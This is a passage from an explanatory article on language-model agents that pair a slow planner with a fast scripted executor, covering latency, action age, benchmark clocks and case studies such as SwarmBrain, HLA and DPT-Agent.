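# Language-Model Planners with Scripted Executors: Fast-and-Slow Control and the Cost of Latency in Real-Time Agents

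## Why a slow model struggles in a world that keeps moving

A large language model produces text one token (a small piece of text) at a time, so a long answer takes a long time. Software agents that use such models read a description or picture of their surroundings, generate text, and finish with an action such as a mouse click, a chess move or a command to a robot. This works well when nothing changes in the meantime, but badly in a video game, a moving vehicle or a shared kitchen, where the agent may need to act several times a second. *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports that a call to a hosted model takes anywhere from seconds to minutes. Some models now answer in a fraction of a second, but those that reason at length still take longer.

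One remedy is to split the agent into a language model that issues high-level commands in the background and a small, quick program that turns the current command into an action at every moment. Researchers often call this "fast and slow" control. Others prefer to use a single fast model, or to have a strong model do all its thinking before play begins. The two sides disagree about how much delay hurts performance, how much the slow model contributes to an agent's score, and how long the agent should follow a plan.

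### How old an action is when it takes effect

An environment that runs on its own updates its state and accepts an action at fixed intervals, called *timesteps* or *ticks*. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts six kinds of game into a test for language models. Its Snake moves 1.5 times a second, its Mario runs at 10 frames a second, and its river shooter runs at 60.

*Latency* is the time from sending an observation to a model to receiving its answer. GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, had a median latency of 14 seconds in Snake, and the snake makes 21 moves in that time. Jev, a *decision model* that picks one option from a supplied list instead of writing text, took a third of a second. A model with a low median latency can still be slow on some calls. MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed, a language model that its maker promotes for speed, usually answered within a second in Mario,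 but one answer in twenty took more than 13 seconds, or over 130 frames.

Even so, latency understates the problem, because an answer may have to sit until the next tick before the environment accepts it. Pan and colleagues therefore also measure *action age*, the time from an observation to the moment the action based on it takes effect. With times *t* for the observation, the response and the application of the action:

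latency = *t*(response) − *t*(observation)

action age = *t*(application) − *t*(observation)

On a robot, the age also includes time spent on perception, communication and queuing, so *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of learning robots, recommends that evaluations report the age alongside latency.

A game of Snake from Pan and colleagues shows what the difference can do. The snake is heading down the board. The model receives the state at tick 201, when a left turn is safe, and it answers LEFT. If the clock starts exactly at tick 201, events run like this:

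| Time since the observation | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 ms (tick 201) | The state goes to the model; a left turn is safe |
| 667 ms (tick 202) | No answer yet, so the snake moves down one square |
| 824 ms | The answer arrives: LEFT |
| 1,333 ms (tick 203) | The snake turns left into a piece of decoy food and dies |

The latency was 824 ms, but the action age was about 1,333 ms because an environment that accepts actions only on ticks rounds every delay up to a whole number of them. With latency *L* and tick length *T*, the action lands ⌈*L*/*T*⌉ ticks after the observation, here ⌈824/667⌉ = 2. A faster model helps only if it lowers that number. An answer 157 ms quicker would have saved the snake, but cutting the latency from 1,300 ms to 700 ms would have changed nothing, since both round up to two ticks.

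The snake also died because of what it did while the model was working. The *default action* is whatever the environment applies when no answer has arrived in time. Pan and colleagues keep the previous control active, so Mario keeps running towards an enemy while the model decides whether to jump. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) chose a default for each game. The agent keeps its direction in Snake and in the road-crossing game Freeway, and stands idle in the cooking game Overcooked. Standing idle loses a cook a little time but could get a pedestrian on a motorway killed, so the choice of default affects how hard a test is. According to *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, robot builders seldom specify the default, even though a robot could hold its pose, continue its last command or retreat to a safe state.

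*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026), a paper on agents that operate ordinary computer screens, calls an action *stale* if it was valid on the screen the agent saw but is no longer valid on the screen that receives it. A click can therefore be stale after half a second if the button has moved, or still valid after a minute if nothing on the page has moved. The definition also separates bad timing from bad judgement, since an action that was wrong from the start does not count as stale.

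### Turn-based and real-time loops

Most agent software hides all of this, because its main loop stops the environment until the model has finished:

```
obs = env.reset()
while not done:
    action = model.decide(obs)      # nothing moves during this line
    obs, done = env.step(action)
```

Wen and colleagues set this loop, which they take from the widely used toolkit OpenAI Gym, against one that advances at a fixed rate. With the model running in the background, a real-time loop looks roughly like this:

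```
request = model.start(env.observe())
while not done:
    wait_for_next_tick()
    ready = request.finished()
    action = request.answer() if ready else DEFAULT
    done = env.step(action)
    if ready:
        request = model.start(env.observe())
```

A model that takes 14 seconds to respond supplies one action in this loop, and the default action then fills about twenty ticks of Snake. The model's action is based on the board as it was 14 seconds earlier.

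*Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the difference for reinforcement learning, in which agents are trained by trial, error and reward. In the standard setting, an agent is a function that maps a state to an action, and no time passes while it chooses. In the real-time setting, the rules of the environment and the rewards stay the same, but the environment advances one frame at fixed intervals and applies whatever action the agent has submitted by then, or a fallback if there is none. The agent becomes a procedure that takes time to run, so frames pass while it thinks. Travnik and colleagues had pointed out this mismatch in 2018, and in 2019 Ramstedt and Pal worked out the case in which an agent has exactly one timestep to choose its next action. Muppidi and colleagues let the agent choose how many frames to spend thinking.

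In the speed versions of the board games Hex and Go, the board doesn't change while a player thinks, and only that player's clock runs down. Thinking still uses up the player's time, but the chosen move is never out of date. Snake is harder because the position also changes while the player thinks.

### Planner and executor

A model that cannot answer within one tick can still make decisions that come up less often. A split agent therefore pairs a slow *planner* with a fast *executor*. The planner is a language model that outputs goals or high-level commands, and the executor turns the current command into an action at every tick.

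Liu and colleagues built an early agent of this kind for Overcooked, a game in which players chop, cook and serve dishes against deadlines at about three moves a second. An *atomic action* is the smallest action the game accepts in one timestep, a move up, down, left or right. A *macro action* is a high-level command, such as "chop lettuce", that takes many timesteps. Their agent had 21 macro actions, and a script found the path and made the moves.

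Suppose that fetching and chopping a lettuce takes twelve timesteps, or four seconds. A model that needs two seconds per answer can have the next command ready before the cook finishes the current one. If the model had to pick every action itself, it would miss about six timesteps for each action it chose. Experiments often use such a system, in which a language model picks every action with no separate executor, as the *pure prompting baseline*.

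A *scripted executor* consists of hand-written rules, a state machine (a set of situations with rules for moving between them), a behaviour tree or a search routine, and it makes no model calls. Other executors are small trained models. With a *code policy*, a language model writes a program that then chooses the actions, with no planner during play. Even with a separate executor, a planner's commands are still based on an old observation. A *stale plan* is one based on a state of the world that has since changed in a way that matters, as when another player has already chopped the lettuce.

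Roboticists used layered controllers long before language models, with real-time control at the bottom, action sequencing in the middle and planning on top, as *Model-driven engineering approach to design and implementation of robot control system* (2013) recounts. Game programmers developed the behaviour tree, a branching set of checks and actions. A signal runs through the tree at a fixed rate, so an urgent branch can interrupt an unfinished action. *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Iovino, Scukins and colleagues, 2020) traces the behaviour tree to designers who found state machines hard to extend and reuse.

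### Paused, wall and token clocks

Whether a test shows the effects of a model's delay depends on what the test's clock does while the model is thinking. Researchers use three kinds of clock, and *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran all three on the same tasks.

Under a *paused clock*, the environment stops while the model computes, as in the turn-based loop. The results show whether the model picks good actions, regardless of how long it takes to choose them. They can mislead anyone who plans to deploy the system. In RT-Safe, a robot test covered in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, collisions rose about twelvefold when the world kept moving, though the robots completed about as many tasks.

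Under a *wall clock*, or live clock, the environment keeps running for as long as the model takes to respond. This setup is the closest to actual use, but its results depend on one provider's servers, network and load that day, so the same model may score differently next month on faster hardware.

A *token clock* tries to keep the price of thinking while removing the hardware. Simulated time advances by a fixed amount for each token the model generates. In Tang and colleagues' version the delay is

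Δ*t* = *n* / (*B* · *f*)

where *n* is the number of tokens the model generates between receiving an observation and committing to an action, *B* is the number of tokens that make up one observation interval, and *f* is the number of observations per simulated second. The product *B* · *f* is the number of tokens charged per simulated second. They set *B* to 64 and *f* to 1, so a model that generates 640 tokens acts 640 / 64 = 10 simulated seconds after its observation, and it never sees the nine frames in between. If it finishes without a valid action, the test harness substitutes "wait".

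The token clock counts hidden reasoning as well as the visible answer. It leaves out the time spent reading the input and carrying out the click, and it assigns the same time per token to a large, slow model as to a small, quick one. It therefore measures how many output tokens a model uses, which is only part of how fast the model would be in practice. Decision models are excluded from the comparison because they provide no output token counts.

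The rate for converting tokens into time is also a choice. Wen and colleagues had earlier used a token clock, in which the game takes one step for every 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. For the DeepSeek models they tested, physical time rose with token count in a nearly perfect straight line, at about 0.047 seconds per token. At that speed, 640 tokens take 30 seconds, whereas Tang and colleagues count them as 10. A step of 8,000 tokens lasts around six minutes, while the snake in Pan and colleagues' test moves every two-thirds of a second, yet both count as "real time". Wen and colleagues add that comparing different models on a token clock may be unfair, since models split text into tokens differently.

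The test suites' names are also easy to confuse. Pan and colleagues run their RealtimeBench with paused, live and sped-up clocks. Tang and colleagues' Realtime-Bench, with a hyphen, has 50 web and game tasks. Wen and colleagues' Real-Time Reasoning Gym has three games and mainly uses its token clock.

### The "fast and slow" label

The split design takes its name from dual-process theories in psychology, which distinguish quick, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* popularized the labels System 1 and System 2 for the two kinds. Liu and colleagues say this pair inspired their design, and they named two of its modules Fast Mind and Slow Mind.

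The psychology of fast and slow systems is less settled than its use in agent design suggests. Keren (2026), in *On the Goals and Limitations of Psychological Science*, quotes Kahneman's warning that the two are "not systems in the standard sense" and that neither is located in any one part of the brain. In letters to Keren, Kahneman defended them as a story that helps people make sense of behaviour, but Keren worried that readers take such a story literally. Türkoğlu and Demir (2026), in *Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology*, review a further objection, that speed, automaticity, low effort and lack of awareness do not reliably occur together even in people.

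Only the difference in speed carries over from the theory of human thinking to software agents. In the best-known version of the theory, the quick process proposes an answer and the slow one corrects it when necessary, whereas in a planner-executor agent the slow component gives the order first and the quick one carries it out. The "fast" part may be a state machine, a vision network or another language model. Wen and colleagues, whose agent runs two language models side by side, write that they have no empirical evidence that it precisely models the human dual system.

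## How a language-model planner and a scripted executor divide control

A planner and an executor can share control of an agent only if the executor never has to wait for the planner. Designers usually run them in separate loops connected by a small piece of shared memory, the *command buffer*. The planner loop writes a command to the buffer whenever the language model finishes an answer. The executor loop reads the buffer at every tick and acts on whatever it finds.

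### The two loops

Softmax's *The Player SDK*, the documentation for a Python framework for game-playing agents, sets out this arrangement in general form. One round has five steps:

1. The program copies the current state of the game and summarises it as text.
2. It sends the text to the model in the background, while the game and the executor carry on.
3. When the answer arrives, the program checks it against a fixed *command vocabulary*, the list of commands that the executor has code for.
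4. A valid command replaces the old one in the buffer. An invalid answer changes nothing.
5. At every tick, the executor reads the buffer and turns the command into one atomic action.

As two concurrent loops, this looks roughly as follows:

```
# Planner loop (runs in the background)
while running:
    seen_at  = clock.tick
    snapshot = copy(state)                          # quick copy
    reply    = model.generate(summarise(snapshot))  # may take seconds
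    command  = parse(reply)
    if command in VOCABULARY and feasible(command, state):
        buffer.write(command, expires = seen_at + LIFETIME)

# Executor loop (runs once per tick)
while running:
    wait_for_next_tick()
    state.update(env.observe())
    command = buffer.read()
    if command is missing or expired:
        command = DEFAULT
    if emergency(state):
        action = reflex(state)
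    else:
        action = next_step(command, state)
    if not legal(action, state):
        action = SAFE_ACTION
    env.apply(action)
```

The only slow line in the sketch is the call to the model, and the executor doesn't wait for the loop that contains it. Shared memory can accidentally bring the wait back, because two loops that use the same data normally take turns using a lock. If the planner loop held the lock during a four-second model call, the executor would freeze for four seconds, so Softmax tells developers never to hold a lock during a model call. The sketch holds the lock only long enough to copy the state.

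A command stays in this buffer after the executor reads it, so one answer from the planner can shape the agent's actions at every tick until another command replaces it. Buffers in some real-time test environments work differently. In *ROAR* (2026), a benchmark built on multiplayer shooting games, the environment applies each buffered action once and then falls back on the default action.

### What the executor adds to a command

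To carry out a command such as "go to the engine room", the executor first has to find a route. In Crewrift, a game of hidden roles in which some crew members are secretly killers, characters also have momentum, so the executor must speed up and brake along the way. Softmax's *Crewrift strategy* leaves route-finding and movement control to the part of the program that produces button presses, so the planner handles neither.

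The executor also has to recheck that a command is legal, even though the planner loop has already checked it. "Chop the lettuce" may be valid when it arrives, but two ticks later another cook may be blocking the next square of the path.

A robot can't wait for a language model in an emergency. *TypeGo* (Chen, Schott and Zhong, 2026) describes a control system for a four-legged robot that handles emergencies with *reflexes*, pairs of a condition and an action. A user writes a reflex in ordinary language, for example to step back half a metre when anything comes within 0.2 metres. A language model translates it into Python ahead of time, and the robot then evaluates that code 100 times a second without calling the model. In one test, a person stepped in front of the robot while it was searching for a ball. The robot avoided the person and resumed the search, and switching between the two added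 about 0.05 seconds. When a user interrupted the same search with a new instruction, which did need the model, the overhead was 1.42 seconds.

When a command is interrupted, the system also needs a rule for whether to resume it. In TypeGo, the robot resumes its task after a reflex, but a new task from the user replaces the old one, which resumes only if the user asks for it. A priority number alone would specify which task takes precedence, but not whether the interrupted task resumes.

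When the buffer holds no valid command, the executor follows a *default command*, such as "keep gathering minerals", and still handles routes, legality checks and reflexes. A default command is broader than the default action from the previous section, which is a single move that the environment fills in. Softmax requires a legal scripted fallback on every path that depends on a model, because an agent that crashes or times out in its games scores zero or takes a loss.

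Finally, each command carries an expiry time, or *time to live*. If an agent loses its connection to the model, it returns to the default when its last command expires instead of following that command indefinitely.

### Rules or search

The developer writes a rule-based executor's behaviour in advance, as a state machine or a behaviour tree. The executor is fast because checking a few conditions takes far less than a tick. But a state machine with *n* states has *n*(*n* − 1) possible transitions between them, which is 6 for three states and 90 for ten, and the developer must decide when each one should happen. A behaviour tree organises the same decisions in branches. In *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models* (2025), for example, a language model interprets the user's request to select which behaviour the tree runs. Large trees become hard to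 read and debug, and neither structure helps in a situation the developer did not foresee.

A search-based executor computes its behaviour as needed. The most familiar kind, path search, explores squares outward from the agent until it finds a route to the target. If a corridor is blocked, the next search goes around it without a special rule. *Classical automated planning* extends the idea from routes to actions in general. The developer describes each action by its *preconditions*, which must hold before the action, and its *effects*, which hold afterwards. A search program then looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to the goal. Despite its name, classical planning belongs to the executor, since a language model still chooses the goal.

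Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir (2025), in *LLM Reasoner and Automated Planner*, paired a language model with such a search program to control characters in a training simulator for firefighters. Their test scene has a burning car with a person called Peter inside, a fire extinguisher and a safe zone. The character's program repeats five steps:

1. It generates the goals that are possible in the current scene, such as "save Peter" and "put out the fire".
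2. It compares the scene with what the character has already perceived and records anything new.
3. If there is something new, the language model receives the character's role, its memories and the numbered list of goals, and picks one.
4. If the goal or the state of the world has changed, a search program called Fast Downward computes a new sequence of actions.
5. The character takes the first action in the sequence.

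In a simplified version of the scene, the firefighter stands by the burning car and the extinguisher is somewhere else. Taking the extinguisher requires the firefighter to be in the same place as it, and putting out the fire requires the firefighter to be holding it. From these preconditions, the search can derive a four-step plan that nobody had to write down: go to the extinguisher, take it, return to the car, and put out the fire. If someone moved the extinguisher, a new search would produce a new plan.

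The list of goals also solves the validation problem. The program offers only goals that are feasible at that moment, so the model is unlikely to choose an impossible one, and the program only has to read the number of the chosen option from the model's reply.

The search finds a sound way to reach whichever goal the model picked, but it does not guarantee that the goal is a good one. Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir told one firefighter agent to put fires first and another to put people first. The second always rescued Peter, while the first usually fought the fire but sometimes rescued Peter instead. They report observations from nine small scenarios, with no success rates.

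Timing is the other weak point. The model, a small version of Mistral running on a mid-range computer, answered in about half a second, and Fast Downward finished immediately in a world with a handful of objects. But the five steps run in sequence, so a character that perceives something new waits for both before it acts. A half-second delay matters little when the action is walking to an extinguisher. At 10 ticks a second, though, it would last five ticks, and the model call would have to move into a background loop. A search over hundreds of objects might also have to run in the background, since its running time depends on the problem and can grow quickly. Rules are therefore safer for emergencies, while search is better for routes and sequences with many possible arrangements, and one executor can use both.

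### SwarmBrain, an early full example

*SwarmBrain* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applied the split to StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and send armies against each other. When it was published in January 2024, GPT-4 could take more than 20 seconds to write 2,000 tokens, while strong human players issue five or six commands a second in heavy fighting. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites SwarmBrain as a system that made the separation of slow planning and fast control explicit. PUBG Ally, a teammate deployed in a commercial shooter, divides control the same way.

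SwarmBrain played the Zerg race against the game's built-in computer opponent, which played Terran. Its planner called GPT-3.5-turbo twice per round. The first call set strategy, using a prompt that described the map as a grid of 16 mineral fields, with the Zerg base at A1 and the enemy base at B1. The prompt also listed the units at each field and what they were doing, the buildings, the research so far, any enemies in sight and the previous round's commands. The model replied with an analysis and about twenty actions in order of urgency. The second call rewrote those actions in a fixed format of unit, action and target, so `(Overlord, A1)->(Move)->(B1)` sends a flying scout from the home base to the enemy's.

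A script then extracted the parts of each command by matching text patterns. If the game did not yet allow an action, for example because a required building was missing, the script held the command until it did. It also repaired flawed commands. When the model ordered a worker at A2 to build something but none was there, the script sent one from elsewhere. When the model gave "Opponent's expansions and map control" as a destination, the script searched for words like "opponent" and substituted B1. Such repairs let the plan continue, but the agent then does something slightly different from what the model ordered.

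The executor was a set of state machines, one for each type of unit:

- **Drones**, the workers, gather by default. If attackers are weaker than the Drones nearby, as when up to three Marines (basic infantry) arrive, the closest Drones fight back while the rest keep working. Against a stronger force they flee.
- **Overlords**, the scouts, stay idle until something attacks them, and then flee towards friendly units or the edge of the map.
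- **Zerglings**, which are small, fast fighters, attack enemy soldiers first and then the enemy's workers. Small groups that come under attack away from the main fighting retreat.

SwarmBrain won every match against the four easiest opponents that Shao and colleagues tried and 23 of 30 (76%) against the fifth, called Hard, though the game has harder settings. All matches took place on one map with the same starting corners. The model took about ten seconds to give its first answer, which would have left the twelve starting Drones without new orders, so the researchers began each match only after it had finished. It made its later decisions while the game was running.

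The seven defeats are more informative than the win rate. In three, the scripts failed to carry out the model's commands correctly, which suggests that parsing deserves as much care as strategy. In two, the model gave orders that wrecked the economy, such as building an extra base at B2, deep in enemy territory. In the last two, it built the wrong army for the late game. None was attributed to slow reflexes. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025) describes a stricter approach for simulated household agents, in which the model may output only object identifiers separated by commas, so the executor has almost no free text to misread. Each identifier expands into a fixed routine of walking to the object, picking it up and dropping it.

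Shao and colleagues also tried GPT-4-turbo as the planner. It analysed the game more accurately than GPT-3.5-turbo but completed about three rounds a minute, while GPT-3.5-turbo completed six, or twelve with a shorter reasoning format. GPT-4-turbo sometimes sent reinforcements too late and lost, so they kept GPT-3.5-turbo, even though it made errors such as ordering gas extractors at a field with no base. For attacks in progress, they wrote a second prompt that told the model not to print its analysis, which halved the response time.

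The test of the state machines is much less thorough. Screenshots show Zerglings attacking buildings without the state machines and attacking enemy workers with them, which is plainly better play. The test does not compare win rates for the two versions, so it does not show how much the state machines contributed to the 76%.

### Forty ticks under an old command

To see the effect of a planner's delay, suppose that the planner takes 4 seconds per answer, that each call starts as soon as the last one ends, and that the executor runs at 10 ticks a second. Each call then spans 4 × 10 = 40 ticks, during which the executor keeps following the previous command. Suppose also that the executor follows SwarmBrain's rules and that the current command sends the Zerglings from A1 to attack B1.

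| Tick | What happens | What the script does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A summary of a quiet map goes to the model | Zerglings keep moving towards B1 |
| 5 | Three Marines reach the workers at A1 | The nearest Drones fight back; the rest keep mining |
| 15 | Four more Marines arrive | The Drones flee |
| 25 | The Zerglings find the entrance to B1 walled off with buildings | It has no rule for a wall, so the attack stalls |
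| 40 | The model's answer arrives: build a new base at A2 | It accepts the command, which is legal |
| 80 | The first answer based on the attack arrives | It can now bring the Zerglings home |

Within a tick or so, the script saves many of the workers. It can't call the Zerglings back, because no rule in a Zergling's state machine refers to the Drones' situation at A1. It also can't recognize that the wall blocks the entrance. Shao and colleagues report that walling off an entrance defeated SwarmBrain, whose text summary of the map did not show how buildings blocked it. A script handles problems that a developer foresaw and that a unit can solve where it stands, but moving forces across the map, changing what to build and abandoning a failed attack must wait for the planner.

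The command at tick 40 is more dangerous than the wait before it. It passes the legality check because a base at A2 is allowed, but it was based on an earlier state of the map with no Marines. A stale plan is usually still valid but no longer sensible. An executor can catch it only if the developer has also written a check for when a command makes sense, such as "expand only if no enemy is in the home base".

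The planner can also take almost twice its latency to respond to an event, because an event that happens just after an observation misses the current call and has to wait for the next one to finish. With a latency of *L* and back-to-back calls, the delay between an event and a command that takes it into account is between *L* and 2*L*, which here is 4 to 8 seconds. For SwarmBrain, at six rounds a minute, it would be 10 to 20 seconds. Cancelling the current call and starting again at tick 5 would bring an answer that reflects the event forward to tick 45, but the answer due at tick 40 would be lost. Whether such interruptions are worthwhile is discussed later, along with when to replan.

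The same arithmetic sets a minimum expiry time. Each command takes effect when its observation is 4 seconds old and must last until the observation is 8 seconds old. If commands expire 6 seconds after the observation, the agent spends 2 of every 4 seconds on its default command even when nothing has gone wrong.

Units can also finish a command early. If the Zerglings finish at tick 20, they have nothing to do until tick 40. Several systems fill such gaps by having the planner queue steps ahead. TypeGo queues three steps, each of which can have a condition, such as approaching the apple only if it is visible. Across five tasks with ten trials each, the robot waited an average of 0.62 seconds between steps, compared with 1.25 seconds for a version that called the model after each step, but queueing used about three times as many tokens. *RA-RT* (2026), another robot system, lets the planner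 queue a skill once its inputs are known, but the executor starts the skill only after verifying the outcome of the earlier steps.

### How much a command should cover

The division of control depends on how long a command lasts. Without a queue, a planner that takes 40 ticks to respond can use "defend the home base" but not "move one square left," which ends well before the next command arrives. Broader commands require fewer planner calls but leave more decisions to the script.

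Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, measured this trade-off in NetHack, a difficult dungeon game that advances only when the player acts. They gave 14 language models either the game's basic commands, a library of 78 scripted skills such as "explore" and "fight", or both. With skills alone, the models made about a fifth as many calls per game and cost 86% less to run. Average progress through the game also rose, from 0.69% to a still small 1.98%.

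The skill library had gaps. In one game, GPT-5 was stuck in a vault where a guard demanded that it drop its gold, and the library had no skill for that. After several useless calls, it used basic commands to drop the gold and walk out, then went back to exploring with skills. Models given both skills and basic commands made 95% as much progress as with skills alone, at 2.3 times the cost, and their performance generally fell less when the researchers removed a family of skills.

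That remedy is much weaker in real time. NetHack waits for each move, so walking out of the vault one step at a time costs only money. With the 4-second planner above, each step would take 40 ticks, giving an enemy plenty of time to interfere. A real-time agent needs a vocabulary that covers the awkward cases in advance, because improvising with atomic actions is usually too slow.

Letting the planner override the script's reflexes gives it more kinds of command without making each command shorter. In *RTSGAMEBENCH*, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026) built an agent for Beyond All Reason, a strategy game that handles pathfinding and target selection itself. The model sorts its units into groups and gives each group one of three orders: move, stop or "move_force". A group on an ordinary move stops to fight any enemy it meets and then carries on, while a group under "move_force" keeps going. Fighting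 on contact is usually right, but it would ruin a retreat or a dash past the enemy's defences. The planner can also give a group a small graph of follow-up orders, which the script activates when the group's own state meets a condition. The game pauses while the model responds, so the results do not show how well this approach copes with real delay.

At the broad end, the executor is a complete scripted player and the planner adjusts its settings. *Adaptive Command* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lets people talk to a language model while playing StarCraft II. When a player asks for an army of flying units, the model changes the settings of a behaviour tree, which then does the building and fighting. The model's delay matters little because it has to answer only when the player asks for something. But the tree determines how well the agent fights, so a better planner can choose a better army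 without improving how the script handles it in battle. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the tree may limit performance.

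## The case for a scripted executor: cooking games and a shooter teammate

Ma and colleagues used a behaviour tree that always gave their StarCraft agent something to do, accepting that it limited how well the agent could fight. Builders of computer-controlled teammates defend the same trade-off on practical grounds. A script responds within a tick, so an agent can take cover or put out a fire while the language model is still generating its output. The script also checks which moves the game allows, so a muddled command should at worst send the agent on the wrong errand. Because a language model sets the goals, people can steer the agent in ordinary speech.

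Two research groups tested these claims in cooking games. The games company KRAFTON has since used a similar design for a teammate in a commercial shooter, but has published much less about how well it works.

### Hierarchical Language Agent: a cook that takes spoken orders

Liu and colleagues published the Hierarchical Language Agent (HLA) in December 2023, and it runs on models that are now old. It plays a cooking game with tight time limits. A soup cooks in 15 seconds, and the pot catches fire if the soup stays in it for another 25. Orders expire after 60 or 70 seconds, and a game lasts 100. The agent makes 2.5 moves a second, or 3.5 on the fastest map.

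The agent has three parts. *Slow Mind*, which uses GPT-3.5, infers what the human player wants and talks to them. *Fast Mind*, a compressed 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, picks the next macro action. The *Executor* is a script that turns the macro action into moves. Despite its name, Fast Mind is part of the planner, and only the Executor runs at the speed of the game.

Suppose that the human player says "Chop 3 tomatoes":

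1. The order goes to Slow Mind and Fast Mind at the same time.
2. Fast Mind works from the player's raw words and picks "Chop Tomato" after about a second.
3. The Executor searches for a path to the tomatoes, takes one to a free chopping board, chops it with eight interactions and leaves it on an empty counter.
4. Slow Mind, meanwhile, has needed about 0.7 seconds to restate the order in a clear form. Fast Mind uses that version for its later choices.
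5. Slow Mind regularly compares the agent's finished actions with the order. After the third tomato, it clears the order and tells the player.

If the player then says "one more", Slow Mind looks up the previous order and infers that the player wants a tomato. Also sending the raw words to Fast Mind saves time and seldom does harm. In games with people, 84% to 88% of Fast Mind's immediate choices matched the action it chose after receiving Slow Mind's interpretation.

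Fast Mind doesn't have the last word on the macro action either. A small model often picks something pointless, so Liu and colleagues combine its preference with a value that they wrote by hand:

log *U*(*a*|*s*) ∝ log *P*(*a*|*s*) + *α* · *V*(*a*|*s*)

Here *P* is the probability that the model gives to macro action *a* in state *s*, *V* is the hand-written value of that action for the score, and *α* is the weight on *V*. The agent takes the action with the highest *U*. For example, *V* is 0.5 for chopping an ingredient that an order needs and 1.0 for plating a soup that is about to burn.

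Suppose the model gives "Chop Onion" a probability of 0.6 and "Plate Alice Soup" 0.3, while the soup is about to burn. With *α* at 0.5, chopping scores higher, at −0.26 against −0.70 for plating. With *α* at 3, plating scores higher, at 1.80 against 0.99. HLA keeps *α* low while a player's order is outstanding and raises it afterwards, so the agent first carries out the order and then follows the designers' idea of good cooking.

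### Removing one part at a time

To find out what each part contributes, Liu and colleagues built three agents that each lack one part. The Slow-Mind-Only agent has GPT-3.5 choose the macro actions as well as talk. The Fast-Mind-Only agent has the small model handle interpretation, chat and action. The No-Executor agent keeps both models but has Fast Mind choose every move, and adds the positions of all items to its prompt.

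| Agent | Seconds from order to first macro action | Difficult orders carried out, of 30 | Average score with human partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLA, complete | 1.07 | 26 | 116 |
| Fast-Mind-Only | 2.30 | 15 | 81 |
| Slow-Mind-Only | 4.16 | 17 | 69 |
| No-Executor | none (0.71 per move) | 0 | not tested |

The 30 difficult orders included quantities ("Please chop 3 onions"), hints ("Bob Soup is about to timeout!") and references to earlier orders ("Cook it again!"). An agent passed an order if it succeeded within 60 seconds in at least three of five attempts. All four of HLA's failures began when Slow Mind misinterpreted the player's message, such as when it found no request in "Why are we always short of tomatoes?"

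Liu and colleagues also report that HLA takes an average of 0.08 seconds per atomic action, against 0.28 for the best of the weaker agents. For each agent with an Executor, they divided the time to produce a macro action by the number of moves in it, so HLA's 1.07 seconds covered roughly 13 moves. A player who gives an order still waits about a second for the first move. The script helps because one answer from the model produces about a dozen moves, whereas the No-Executor agent takes 0.71 seconds for every move in a kitchen that normally accepts one every 0.4 seconds.

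That agent also did badly for another reason. In a game with a silent partner, it scored −20, the lowest possible result, because it kept pressing left against the tomato counter. HLA scored 55 in the same test. This is the only comparison that isolates the script. It shows that a compressed 13-billion-parameter model from 2023 could not steer a cook from a list of coordinates, but it is weak evidence about the fast models of 2026.

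The other two weakened agents kept the Executor, so their losses reflect how the language models share the work. Each had to write a chat message and choose an action in the same answer, which is slower. The Fast-Mind-Only agent also had no way to tell when it had fulfilled an order. After one request for a soup, it kept cooking that soup when no customer was waiting for it.

Sixty volunteers then played with the three agents that could cook, 15 on each of four maps. They practised with every agent and played one scored round with each. HLA scored highest on every map, followed by Fast-Mind-Only and then Slow-Mind-Only. HLA's proportional lead was largest on a map that separates the two players completely, so that neither can finish an order alone. There HLA averaged 100 points, Fast-Mind-Only 58 and Slow-Mind-Only 33. Individual scores varied a lot, with standard deviations between 19 and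 51 points, but the same ranking on four maps with different people is unlikely to be due to chance. The volunteers also preferred HLA, most clearly over Slow-Mind-Only.

The study supports the claim about steering quite well. It also supports the claim about legal actions, but a legal action can still be useless. Only 83% of HLA's chopping was of ingredients that an open order still needed. The figure for cooking was 95%, and every soup HLA served matched an order.

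### DPT-Agent: a state machine that the model adjusts

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, criticise HLA for still relying on a small language model for its quick decisions, which makes it faster but less capable. They also criticise it for depending on people to tell it what to do, which is a little harsh given that HLA scored 55 points with a silent partner. The first criticism led to a cleaner division of labour.

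DPT-Agent (for "dual process theory") plays a harder version of Overcooked in which burgers earn 15 to 25 points and a missed or wrong order loses 10. A state machine chooses the macro actions and can play an entire game without a language model. By default, it works on the burger order with the least time left. A path search then turns each macro action into moves, at four timesteps a second.

The language model intervenes by writing a short list of urgent tasks. Each task is either the name of an order or an action with a condition attached, in the form of a small piece of Python. In plain words, a list might read:

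```
if fewer than 3 beef patties are cooked or cooking: prepare beef
make a BeefBurger
make a LettuceBurger
```

The state machine goes through the list once and then returns to its default. If all is well, the model should send an empty list. Zhang and colleagues call this *code-as-policy*, but here the model sends new lists throughout the game, whereas some code policies run without further model calls.

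Two slower processes feed the model that writes the lists. One infers what the partner is trying to do, an ability that psychologists call *theory of mind*. The other is *asynchronous reflection*, in which the model reviews the game so far and revises a set of written guidelines while play continues. With *τ* for the history of the game and *s* for its current state, the whole agent is:

```
belief      = LLM(τ, previous belief)
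guidelines  = LLM(τ, belief, previous guidelines)
tasks       = LLM(recent τ, belief, guidelines)
macro       = StateMachine(tasks, s)
move        = Executor(macro)
```

Only the last two lines have to keep up with the game. The first three can take any amount of time, and the state machine uses the most recent list. In one game, the partner was a script that only prepared beef. By timestep 78, about 20 seconds in, the model had written that its partner was focusing on beef and that the agent should handle lettuce, bread and assembly.

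### A lone cook and a very good script

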